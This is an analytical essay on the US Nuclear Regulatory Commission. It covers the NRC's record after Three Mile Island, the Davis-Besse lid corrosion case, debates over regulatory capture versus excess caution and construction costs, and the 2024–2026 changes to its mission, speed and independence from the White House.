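Kemeny's investigators found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it did not put safety first. This preoccupation may have been a promotional habit left over from the AEC, or it may have come from a large backlog of applications and staff who had spent their whole careers reviewing them. The delayed instruments are better evidence that the NRC deferred to the industry, because it had identified a safety measure and put it off when companies objected.

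The NRC also paid $3 million for its own investigation, led by Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, with a staff drawn largely from the agency. He was at least as critical as Kemeny, but he put more of the blame on management than on loyalty to the industry. He described an organisation "that is not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Both he and Kemeny wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners. Carter's advisers thought this would make safety decisions more political, so Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more power. He also removed Hendrie as chairman.

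The NRC stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what to change, and did not grant another full-power licence until August 1980. It created an office to study incidents at operating plants, which would have been the right place to send the inspector's warning. It expanded its programme of resident inspectors, who work at a plant full-time, and required better instruments, more operator training and plans for evacuating people within about ten miles. It fined the plant's owner $155,000 for violations that would have justified $725,000, because the law limited what it could collect.

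### A better record, with several causes

American plants became more reliable after the mid-1980s. They had fewer sudden automatic shutdowns and fewer failures of safety systems, and their workers received less radiation. The number of incidents that the NRC classed as significant also fell. In the 1970s a typical plant produced 50 to 60 per cent of the power it could have produced by running all the time, and by 2010 it produced about 90 per cent.

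The timing of these trends makes them weak evidence that the 1974 split improved safety. If separation had made plants safer on its own, the improvement should have begun before Three Mile Island, not several years after it. There is also no comparison group, because no part of the American nuclear industry stayed under the AEC.

Too many other things changed at the same time. In 1979 the utilities realised that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate each other's plants. It began work in January 1980 with $11 million a year and plans for a staff of 200. One scholar called its method "management by embarrassment". In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, and closed the plant for two years. The institute got the owner's directors to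 replace the company's top managers.

Plant owners also had more experience, better simulators and a growing record of other people's mistakes. Researchers improved the methods Rasmussen had used, so engineers could concentrate on the faults that mattered most. Owners had a financial reason to avoid sudden shutdowns too, because a reactor earns no money while it is idle.

The NRC probably deserves some credit even for what the industry did on its own. The utilities set up their institute partly to limit the "intrusion of government" into their management, so they evidently expected the NRC to intrude if they did nothing. They might have feared the AEC less. But nobody can tell from the falling number of shutdowns how much of the improvement came from fear of the NRC and how much from fear of another meltdown.

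Some failures also did not show up in the statistics. For years the owner of the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut moved the entire core into a storage pool whenever it refuelled, although the rules for older plants allowed only a third. Walker and Wellock report that the NRC knew about this. In November 1995, after employees had complained, the agency changed the plant's licence to permit the practice. An NRC task force later judged the danger to be low, but the agency's inspector general said the NRC should have acted on Millstone's problems much earlier. After a critical cover story in *Time*, the NRC found hundreds of other deficiencies at the site. It required a vote of the commissioners before any of the three reactors could restart, and one never did.

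### The hole at Davis-Besse

Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators at four plants found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out and start a loss-of-coolant accident. A plant had to shut down to inspect its nozzles. In August 2001 the NRC asked the twelve plants most at risk to do this inspection by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

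By November only two of the twelve had not complied. The NRC gave one an extra nineteen days. The other was Davis-Besse, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's scheduled refuelling on 30 March 2002. The company told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, that specialist equipment was hard to get and that northwestern Ohio might be short of power that winter. The same manufacturer had made six similar reactors, and cracks had been found in all six.

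The staff drafted an order to close the plant, which went to the commissioners on 21 November. It described "a potentially hazardous condition". Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002), reconstructed what happened next:

- On 27 November a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked what the company could do to avoid it.
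- On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take some other precautions.
- Later that day, the NRC staff voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people wanted the order.
- A manager then held a second vote on a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was not.
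- On 29 November the official in charge of reactor regulation accepted the February date.

The staff told the commissioners' assistants that the decision did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five principles for accepting a risk. The staff did not write down their full reasons until a year later.

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February as agreed. Inspectors found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles, none of them large enough to be an immediate danger. Then workers repairing a nozzle discovered a cavity in the lid beside it. The leaking water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel and had eaten through about six inches of the lid. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion the industry's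 most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

### How much did the owner's costs count?

Bell concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's staff did not deny considering the cost. One of the agency's official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden", and the official who accepted the February date said it was right to consider a company's costs as long as safety came first.

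All five commissioners rejected the finding. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), called most of Bell's report "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff had considered the cost only after agreeing that six more weeks would be safe. The August notice had always allowed companies to make a case for waiting, and the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks. Nobody who made the decision at the NRC knew about the cavity, and he thought it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them by it.

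He was right about the cavity, which had probably been growing for years and would have been almost as deep on 31 December. But he gave too much weight to the unanimous vote. The staff had drafted an order in November because FirstEnergy could not show that its plant was safe, but by the second vote they were asking each other whether they could show that it was dangerous. Bell found that many of the staff did not want to act without absolute proof of a violation, although the law required only a lack of "reasonable assurance". The NRC had applied the legal standard properly in March 1979, when it closed five plants without evidence that any pipe had broken.

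The staff also worried that FirstEnergy might fight an order in court. They had little reason to, because the company's president had told them that it would shut the plant voluntarily before the end of the year if they were still not convinced, and that a phone call would be enough.

GAO criticised the decision on technical grounds. It hired three professors of nuclear engineering, who found the NRC's risk estimate flawed and too low. GAO added that even this estimate was above the level the NRC normally accepted. The NRC (2004) replied that this last statement was "not factually correct".

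The NRC's lapses before November 2001 are harder to explain as a favour to the owner. A resident inspector saw rust and boric acid on the lid during refuelling in 2000 but did not realise what they might mean. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less than others in the region and left inspectors' jobs there vacant for long periods. FirstEnergy also misled the agency. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the plant. The NRC's own review, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, made 51 recommendations.

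### Capture without a promotional mandate

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In the best-known account of it, George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies have much more to gain from influencing a regulator than ordinary citizens have from watching it. A new safety rule may cost one utility millions of dollars, so the utility sends engineers and lawyers to oppose it. Each of the plant's neighbours gets a slight reduction in a risk that was already small, and few of them will spend a week at a hearing to support the rule. Capture can happen whether or not the law tells the regulator to promote the industry.

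Companies also know more about their plants than the regulator does. The NRC relied on FirstEnergy for photographs of the lid and for an account of earlier inspections. It relied on utilities to report their own incidents, but the Kemeny Commission pointed out that a company that reported a safety problem might have to pay for stricter rules.

People who work on the same machines for years can also come to share assumptions. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC's engineers shared the utilities' preoccupation with big pipe breaks and their belief that operators could only make things better, and no company had to persuade them. Some scholars would call this a kind of capture, though the word is less useful if it covers every mistake a regulator and an industry make together.

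A regulator may also give way because it is easier. A senior NRC official told Bell that lawsuits were so burdensome that the agency tried to be sure of winning before it acted, and was reluctant to act when the facts were "gray". Facts about the inside of a running reactor are often unclear, so this habit favours the owner even if nobody at the NRC intends it to.

Moving reactor development to another agency could not have prevented any of this. But a 1988 law gave the NRC a check that the AEC had lacked, an independent inspector general. Bell held that post when he published findings that all five commissioners considered unfair.

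## Did losing the promotional role make the regulator too cautious?

Licence reviews became much longer, and plants much more expensive, from about 1970, when the AEC still had a duty to promote nuclear power, so losing that duty cannot be the main cause. The NRC does have a reason to demand more than safety requires, because it gains little when it approves a reactor and suffers badly if the reactor fails. In 2024 Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The agency's lawyers read this as requiring it to be efficient, but not to promote nuclear power.

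### Blame without credit

The more careful critics of the NRC blame its staff's incentives rather than any dislike of nuclear power. As the economist Cochrane (2021) presents the argument on his blog, most of the staff joined the agency because they favoured nuclear power. He writes that they "get no credit for approving new plants. But they do own any problems."

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, and the public notices one far more than the other.

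| | The plant would be safe | The plant would be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC approves it | The public gets the electricity and the owner gets the credit | **Mistake:** people may be hurt, and investigators ask why the NRC let the plant run |
| The NRC refuses it, or asks for so much that the owner gives up | **Mistake:** the public loses the electricity and may burn coal or gas instead, but few people blame the NRC | The NRC prevents an accident that nobody will ever know about |

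Suppose that approving an unsafe plant does 99 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. An agency that counted both harms in full would approve a plant if the chance that it was unsafe was below 1 per cent. If the agency counted only a tenth of the harm from refusing safe plants, it would require that chance to be below about 0.1 per cent. Its engineers could be honest and still reject plants that would make the public better off.

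Outright refusals are rare. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), a statistical study of twentieth-century American reactor licensing, found that some companies withdrew their applications but none were refused a licence. Any excess caution would therefore show up as delay and extra requirements.

Josiah Neeley, quoted in R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, describes the NRC's attitude as "if another nuclear plant never comes online, they're fine with that". Some critics add that a safety-only mandate can make the public less safe. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, made this kind of argument about a draft NRC rule for new reactors. It thought the pollution that other power plants may legally emit was far more dangerous than the radiation the rule was meant to prevent, according to American Nuclear Society's *Breakthrough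 Institute tells NRC to go back to the drawing board*. Devanney, in *Conflict of interest yes please*, recalls asking Indonesian officials to compare the hazards of coal and nuclear power. One replied that coal was not his concern because he was a nuclear regulator.

This is a good argument about incentives, but the NRC has also felt pressure in the other direction. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant run for six extra weeks, partly to spare the owner money. The two pressures may well fall on different plants. When the NRC closes a running reactor, the owner loses money at once and complains, but when it discourages a reactor that nobody has ordered yet, there is no owner to complain. The NRC could therefore be too lenient with existing plants and too strict with new ones.

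FREOPP's *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Energy Regulation* proposes increasing the NRC's budget as the country's nuclear capacity grows. This would give the NRC credit for approvals, which it doesn't get now. But it would also give the agency a financial stake in the industry's growth, which might have made it hesitate to close five plants in 1979 over an arithmetical error.

### Reviews were already getting longer

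In Benson's figures, reviews started to lengthen several years before the split in January 1975, which is evidence against the idea that the split made the regulators more cautious. He groups construction permits by their timing relative to the July 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling on environmental reviews.

| Construction permits | Average length of review |
|---|---|
| Issued before the ruling | 14 months |
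| Application filed before the ruling, permit issued after it | 40 months |
| Application filed after the ruling | 33 months |

Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause. The regulators also wrote many new guides on how to design and build plants. New guides peaked at 36 in 1973, under the AEC, and revisions peaked at 30 in 1978, under the NRC. Benson warns that many of the early guides may only have explained existing rules.

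The NRC still bears some responsibility, because reviews for operating licences kept getting longer through the 1970s, after companies had had time to get used to the environmental reviews. But state governments also took a growing part in licensing cases, especially in politically liberal states, and cases with more state involvement took longer.

Orders for new plants did collapse under the NRC and had stopped by 1979. Plants that already had permits continued to open, so nuclear generation more than doubled by 1990. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) points out that no new American reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016.

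Benson lists high interest rates, lower forecasts of demand, and construction costs far over budget among the other reasons utilities abandoned half-built reactors. A company that expects to sell less electricity may not need a new plant of any kind. Congress later unintentionally tested whether licensing was the bottleneck when it raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the early 2000s to handle an expected wave of applications. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) recounts that the nuclear revival did not arrive.

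### How much did regulation add to the cost?

Construction costs clearly rose. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 government study by the Energy Information Administration, put the cost per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars, at about $700 for reactors started in 1966–67 and about $3,100 for those started in 1974–75. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land. The other quarter came from financing, rising prices and longer construction, so high interest rates explain only a small part of the increase.

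The government's statisticians had no direct measure of regulation, so they could not say how much of the extra steel and labour the regulators had demanded. But they found that utilities that managed their own construction had lower costs, which means some of the difference in cost between plants came from management.

The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* makes the strongest case against the regulators. It finds two jumps in cost, each after a major change in the rules. Plants finished after the AEC revised its rules in response to Calvert Cliffs cost about 25 per cent more than earlier ones and took over two years longer. In the second jump, reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and opened later, had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. These figures leave out interest, so the companies must have done more work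 or done it less efficiently.

New rules are especially expensive when they take effect partway through construction. In a 1974 study that Cochrane cites, Congress's auditors listed 23 cases at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee where builders had to add something or tear out and rebuild existing work. The owner expected the plant to cost $300 million and open in 1973, but it cost $1.7 billion and opened in 1981. Inflation accounts for part of the increase in cost.

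Comparing plants before and after an accident cannot separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of other changes at the time. Utilities also slowed or suspended construction because they were short of money or expected less demand, and longer construction usually costs more. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that labour costs, material costs and a lack of standard designs also raised costs. The first cost jump it identifies happened under the AEC, before the split, so it is evidence against strict regulation in general but provides little evidence about the effect of the split.

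In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) compared itemised costs for the same reactor design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. According to the government database they used, much of this was due to new safety rules and the industry's reactions to them. But a survey of construction workers from the period found that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because poor management left them without tools and materials or put several crews in the same space.

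Eash-Gates and colleagues isolated the effect of safety regulation only for the containment building. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. That figure should not be applied to whole plants, because the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the total.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared a well-run plant of 1987 with a typical one, which cost $1.31 billion more, and built a model to work out who caused the difference. In their model, the regulator caused 22 per cent of it, the design and management team 41 per cent, and construction firms and equipment suppliers the rest.

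The 22 per cent attributed to the regulator assumes that it was to blame whenever builders had to redo work because a design was incomplete, which may be unfair. But the comparison also favours the regulator in one respect, because both plants had to meet much the same rules and the model cannot measure what those rules added to the cost of every plant.

Regulation was probably one of the largest causes of the increase, especially when the rules changed during construction, but nobody has produced a reliable figure for its share. The promoters may also have contributed. AIER (2026), a free-market institute critical of the regulators, also blames government subsidies for encouraging manufacturers to build ever larger plants in the 1960s.

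### What other countries paid

Costs rose in France too, but much more slowly. Pielke reports that France built a long series of similar reactors in 65 to 90 months each, while American plants of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200 months. In South Korea, the cost per kilowatt fell by about 40 per cent between the first reactor and the most recent ones. China reports an even steeper fall, although Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that outsiders have rarely been able to verify Asian cost figures.

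The French experience suggests that American costs would have risen somewhat under any regulator, though South Korea's suggests they could have risen less. But a single state-owned company built the South Korean plants, mostly to one design, whereas American utilities bought dozens of designs from four manufacturers. Pielke thinks stable rules and repeated designs both matter, and he would let the NRC order changes during construction only if it found a substantial hazard.

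The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, show how much can go wrong for reasons other than regulation. They cost about $35 billion. In its review, as Pielke summarises it, the Department of Energy blamed unfinished engineering, late deliveries, components that failed 40 to 80 per cent of their tests and workers who had never built a reactor. The NRC's critics can fairly reply that the workers lacked experience because the country had built almost no reactors for thirty years.

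### Did the extra caution buy any safety?

A requirement that corrects a real defect is not excessive just because it costs money. The Browns Ferry fire and the Three Mile Island accident both exposed such defects, and plants that had not corrected them were cheaper partly because they were less safe.

In a 1979 study summarised by Benson, Linda Cohen examined what had delayed construction permit reviews. Hearing boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections from intervenors, yet cases with an objection about accidents took eleven months longer on average. She concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulators' own uncertainty about safety, and that legal manoeuvres had little effect.

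Benson then asked whether reactors that went through longer reviews ran more safely. He counted the incidents that 115 reactors reported to the NRC between 1984 and 2020, and adjusted for each reactor's age, size and builders' experience. Reactors whose operating licence reviews took 10 per cent longer reported about 4 per cent fewer incidents. In the mid-1980s a typical reactor filed about five reports a month, so the difference would have been one fewer report every five months.

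Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Most of these incidents were minor, and nobody knows how well such incidents predict a serious accident. Still, the result counts against the view that the delays achieved nothing.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that such gains are too small to justify their cost because nuclear power was already very safe. It points out that people living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose well below that of a chest X-ray, and that long-term studies have found no effect on their health. This is a strong point about the accident's consequences, but other plants shared the weaknesses that led to the accident, so the low dose does not prove that the NRC's later demands were unnecessary.

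### A new mission

President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act on 9 July 2024. Its main requirements include lower fees for advanced reactors and faster environmental reviews, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025). The Act also gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement to say that the agency would regulate efficiently and would "not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

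The NRC's lawyers did not think this restored the AEC's old role. Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, pointed out that Congress had required the new statement to be consistent with the 1974 law that separated promotion from regulation. An early draft of the bill would have told the NRC to "improve the general welfare", but Congress removed those words. It also left the legal test for a licence unchanged. The NRC therefore still cannot use the country's need for electricity as a reason to approve a doubtful reactor, or count the deaths that a reactor might prevent by replacing a coal plant.

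The commissioners agreed with this reading but wanted different words. Hanson (2025), in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, wanted to stay close to the Act. He argued that telling an agency not to limit something unnecessarily only asks it to avoid a certain kind of action, and implies that some limits are necessary. Caputo, in *Commissioner Caputo's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, wanted the NRC to say that it "enables" nuclear technology. She quoted a 1985 NRC policy, which said that the agency was "not to be promotional" but that its work should fit Congress's goal of using nuclear energy safely.

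The commission chose a version of its mission statement by David Wright and Bradley Crowell, which the NRC (2025) announced on 24 January. Under it, the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology through efficient and reliable regulation, "for the benefit of society and the environment". The previous statement promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety".

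Hanson had objected that the staff could not apply the phrase about benefiting society, because the law lets them judge only whether a plant is safe and secure. Crowell did not share this concern. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, he noted that the Senate committee behind the 1974 Act had said the older law's language about encouraging the industry would not apply to the NRC.

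The NRC therefore has a legal duty to be efficient, but its new statement goes further than the Act required. Congress asked the agency not to get in the way without good reason, while the agency described itself as enabling deployment. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute goes further still. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, he reads the older law as requiring the NRC always to enable nuclear technology while protecting the public.

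People on different sides of the nuclear power debate disagree about whether the change matters. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that it could give the industry "even more ammunition" against safety requirements. In *The NRC's Mission Statement*, Devanney calls the Act toothless. Devanney is closer to right about the law, since a company cannot get a licence by citing a mission statement. Lyman is concerned about arguments inside the agency, where an engineer who wants another test may now have to explain why it is necessary. That could discourage useful demands as well as pointless ones.

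### Faster reviews

In March 2024 TerraPower, a reactor developer, applied to build a 345-megawatt plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Like the Detroit reactor of 1956, it is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The NRC began its formal review that May and expected to finish its safety evaluation in August 2026. It finished on 1 December 2025, and the commissioners authorised the construction permit on 4 March 2026. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor* reports that the safety review came in 11 per cent under budget.

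The process took just under 22 months from the start of the formal review. That is about a third less than the average for applications filed after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, but longer than the 14 months of the AEC's early years. The 22 months exclude the years TerraPower spent preparing its application with the NRC. TerraPower began construction in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

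One fast permit cannot prove that the NRC's new mission was necessary and effective, although Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026) quotes Stein as saying that the speed "proves" it. The review started two months before the Act became law and eight months before the NRC changed its mission statement. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that Natrium was the seventh advanced design the agency had reviewed in recent years, and that all seven reviews finished on time or early. President Trump's executive orders of May 2025, which demanded faster decisions, may also have sped up the review.

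Other work has also sped up. The NRC renewed the operating licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in less than twelve months. Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agency was writing 33 rules at once, when it normally works on three to six a year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that it was rushing and said people had discussed many of the changes for years.

Some of the old delay came from slow voting rather than caution. Stein found that since 2019 the commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on proposals from their staff, although their own procedures allowed 18 to 60. Waiting for a vote does not make a proposal safer, so the NRC could save months by voting faster, without giving up any technical work.

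It is too early to judge whether the faster reviews are as good as the slower ones. TerraPower has permission to build but must still apply for a licence to operate. Its plant will be the first commercial power reactor in the country to rely on "functional containment", a set of barriers that together hold in radioactive material, instead of a conventional containment building. If the NRC missed something, its staff may find it when they review the finished design, or it may appear only after the reactor starts. By then the company will have spent most of its money, which was the trade unions' concern at Lagoona Beach.

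Outsiders may also find the NRC's work harder to check. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the agency had stopped publishing all of its commissioners' votes. He said he trusted the NRC to do good work, but "it's always good to be able to verify that".

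## What protected the regulator from the White House, and what is left?

The NRC was independent in two ways. First, it did not promote nuclear power, because Congress had split the AEC and the Department of Energy did the promoting. Second, its commissioners could disagree with the president without losing their jobs. That protection rested on a 1935 Supreme Court decision, which the Court overruled on 29 June 2026. By then President Trump had already spent more than a year bringing the NRC under White House control. The commission must still follow its statutes, and courts, Congress and insurers can still put pressure on it.

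### Two kinds of independence

An agency can be independent of the president without being separate from the promotion of nuclear power, or the reverse. The president could dismiss the AEC's commissioners only for stated causes, yet they promoted the industry they regulated. A safety inspectorate inside a cabinet department might have nothing to promote and still have to do whatever the president wanted.

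Losing independence from the White House also weakens the regulator's independence from the promoter, because the president directs the Department of Energy. A president who controls both agencies is responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, much as the AEC's five commissioners were.

The NRC had six main protections from the White House.

| Protection | How it worked | Basis |
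|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Five-year terms ended in different years, so a new president inherited most of the commissioners | Law |
| Party balance | No more than three of the five could belong to one party | Law |
| Removal protection | The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Law |
| Fees | Nuclear companies paid most of the NRC's costs, though Congress still set its budget | Law |
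| Freedom from White House review | The commissioners could propose and issue rules without the president's approval | Presidential policy |
| Openness | The ACRS published its advice, and the NRC published commissioners' votes and many staff papers | Partly law, partly the NRC's own practice |

Even with all six protections, the president had some influence. He chose the chairman from among the commissioners, and the White House budget office had a say in the agency's spending requests.

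### Control by executive order

Earlier presidents had let independent agencies write rules without White House approval. In February 2025, Trump ordered them to submit their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that already reviewed the rules of ordinary departments. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that the public now sees a draft NRC rule only after the commission and the office have agreed on it. If they cannot agree, the president decides. The office has reviewed even routine measures, such as certificates for fuel storage casks and the annual rule that sets the NRC's fees.

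In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which dealt only with the NRC. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, he gave the agency 18 months to revise all its regulations, and set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for deciding whether an old one could keep running. He told the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as its safety. AEC Commissioner Harold Vance had reasoned similarly about the Detroit permit in 1956. But an executive order cannot change the legal test for a licence.

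Trump also assigned the NRC a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, his cost-cutting office. The representative was Adam Blake, the founder of a solar energy company. Five federal officials told Camacho that one of Blake's main tasks was to carry out Energy Secretary Chris Wright's nuclear policy, but two Energy Department officials said Blake had not told commissioners how to vote on particular items. The NRC's new general counsel came directly from the Energy Department, and two people familiar with the agency said he sat on a steering committee with one of that department's legal advisers. In Trump's first year back in office, the NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff.

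Much of this comes from anonymous officials, but there is firmer evidence that the department influenced radiation limits. For decades both agencies had required companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", not merely below a fixed limit. In January 2026 Wright dropped the Energy Department's requirement. He signed a memo stating that this would "advance" the department's discussions with the NRC about relaxing its standards. In July the NRC proposed to drop its own requirement.

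The industry had long complained that the requirement was too burdensome, and the NRC may have agreed on the merits. But the head of the department that promotes nuclear power had set out to change the regulator's safety standard.

The NRC has also reduced the role of its outside advisers, the ACRS. In 1957 Congress required the committee to review every application. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses those reviews on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change would help the agency meet Trump's deadlines, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it. It makes sense for the tenth copy of a familiar design, but its effect on safety review depends heavily on who decides what counts as novel.

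### Dismissed by email

Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, chaired the NRC until January 2025, and his term as a commissioner ran until 2029. The White House emailed him on Friday 13 June 2025 to say that his position was "terminated effective immediately", but he did not see the message until Monday.

The email firing Hanson gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". The reason she gave was not inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had fired him "without cause". Camacho reports that Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce.

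The law still protected commissioners from being removed without cause, but only a court could enforce that protection. A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep a member of the National Labor Relations Board out of office while her lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats that order as a sign that the justices might no longer uphold such protections.

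A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Three people told Camacho that the White House personnel director had made it clear to Caputo in a meeting that the energy secretary was in charge. Two others said that she resented not becoming chairman, and was leaving either in protest or before Trump could fire her. If she did fear being fired, Hanson's removal affected another commissioner as well. Caputo had long wanted the NRC to relax rules that she thought excessive, so she was hardly an opponent of the president's policy.

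### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court ended removal protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commission's Democratic members, in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three.

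Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. A president cannot carry out every law alone, so he needs subordinates. Roberts reasoned that the president cannot be responsible for their work unless he can dismiss them, and that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789 when it created the first departments.

The difficulty was that the Court had upheld the same protection for the same commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. The justices reasoned then that the Federal Trade Commission exercised no executive power because it worked partly like a legislature, filling in the details of laws, and partly like a court, deciding cases. In later decisions the Court came to treat such work as executive when an agency does it. An agency that applies Congress's instructions to private parties is using executive power, Roberts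 wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court, so its members must answer to the president.

The justices did not rule on the NRC, but it also writes binding rules, decides licensing cases and fines companies, so it would probably fail the same test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the president's full control. The Congressional Research Service, more cautiously, says similar protections at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing".

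The statute still requires fixed terms and party balance, but Sotomayor pointed out that these mean little without protection from removal. The president may not appoint a fourth commissioner from his own party, but he can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The Federal Trade Commission was down to two members, both Republicans. The NRC had three Republicans and two Democrats in February 2026, and the Democrats probably now serve only as long as the president allows.

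On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case when Trump fired her. The vote was five to four. Roberts argued from history that the First and Second Banks of the United States, from the country's early decades, had influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. He added that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country gave up such a bank, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026).

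A nuclear regulator could also claim that political control might lead to disaster, but it has no predecessor from the 1790s. Jud Mathews, a law professor, concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) that the NRC therefore cannot use the exception, however technical or dangerous its subject. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should get special treatment. The majority explained why the Federal Reserve is old enough to qualify, but not why age should matter more than the harm political control might do.

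### Reactors approved by the department that promotes them

A company needs an NRC licence to sell electricity from a reactor. But the 1974 Act left the safety of most government reactors to what became the Department of Energy, and in May 2025 Trump used that authority to open another route for new designs. In Executive Order 14301, he directed the department to speed up reactor testing and aim for at least three new reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

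On this route the company submits its safety analysis to the department. Antares, founded in 2023, was the first to finish, according to Patel (2026) in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*. It began machining the core of its small Mark-0 reactor on 12 January 2026. Two weeks later it announced that the department had approved its preliminary analysis, and on 4 June it announced that the reactor had reached criticality in Idaho.

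Five reactors are known to have reached criticality this way by late 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Valar Atomics' Ward 250 became the second in June. Deployable Energy's Unity had followed by 1 July, and Aalo Atomics' test reactor started early on 4 July, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Oklo announced in August that its Groves reactor in Texas had become the fifth, and the first on private land, according to Patel's *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026).

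These tests are much less dangerous than running a power plant. At least three of the five reactors started at "zero power", with a chain reaction that released almost no energy. A core that has never run at significant power contains few fission products, so it produces little heat after shutdown. The department has shown that it can approve such tests quickly, but these approvals are weak evidence of how well it would judge a reactor running at full power.

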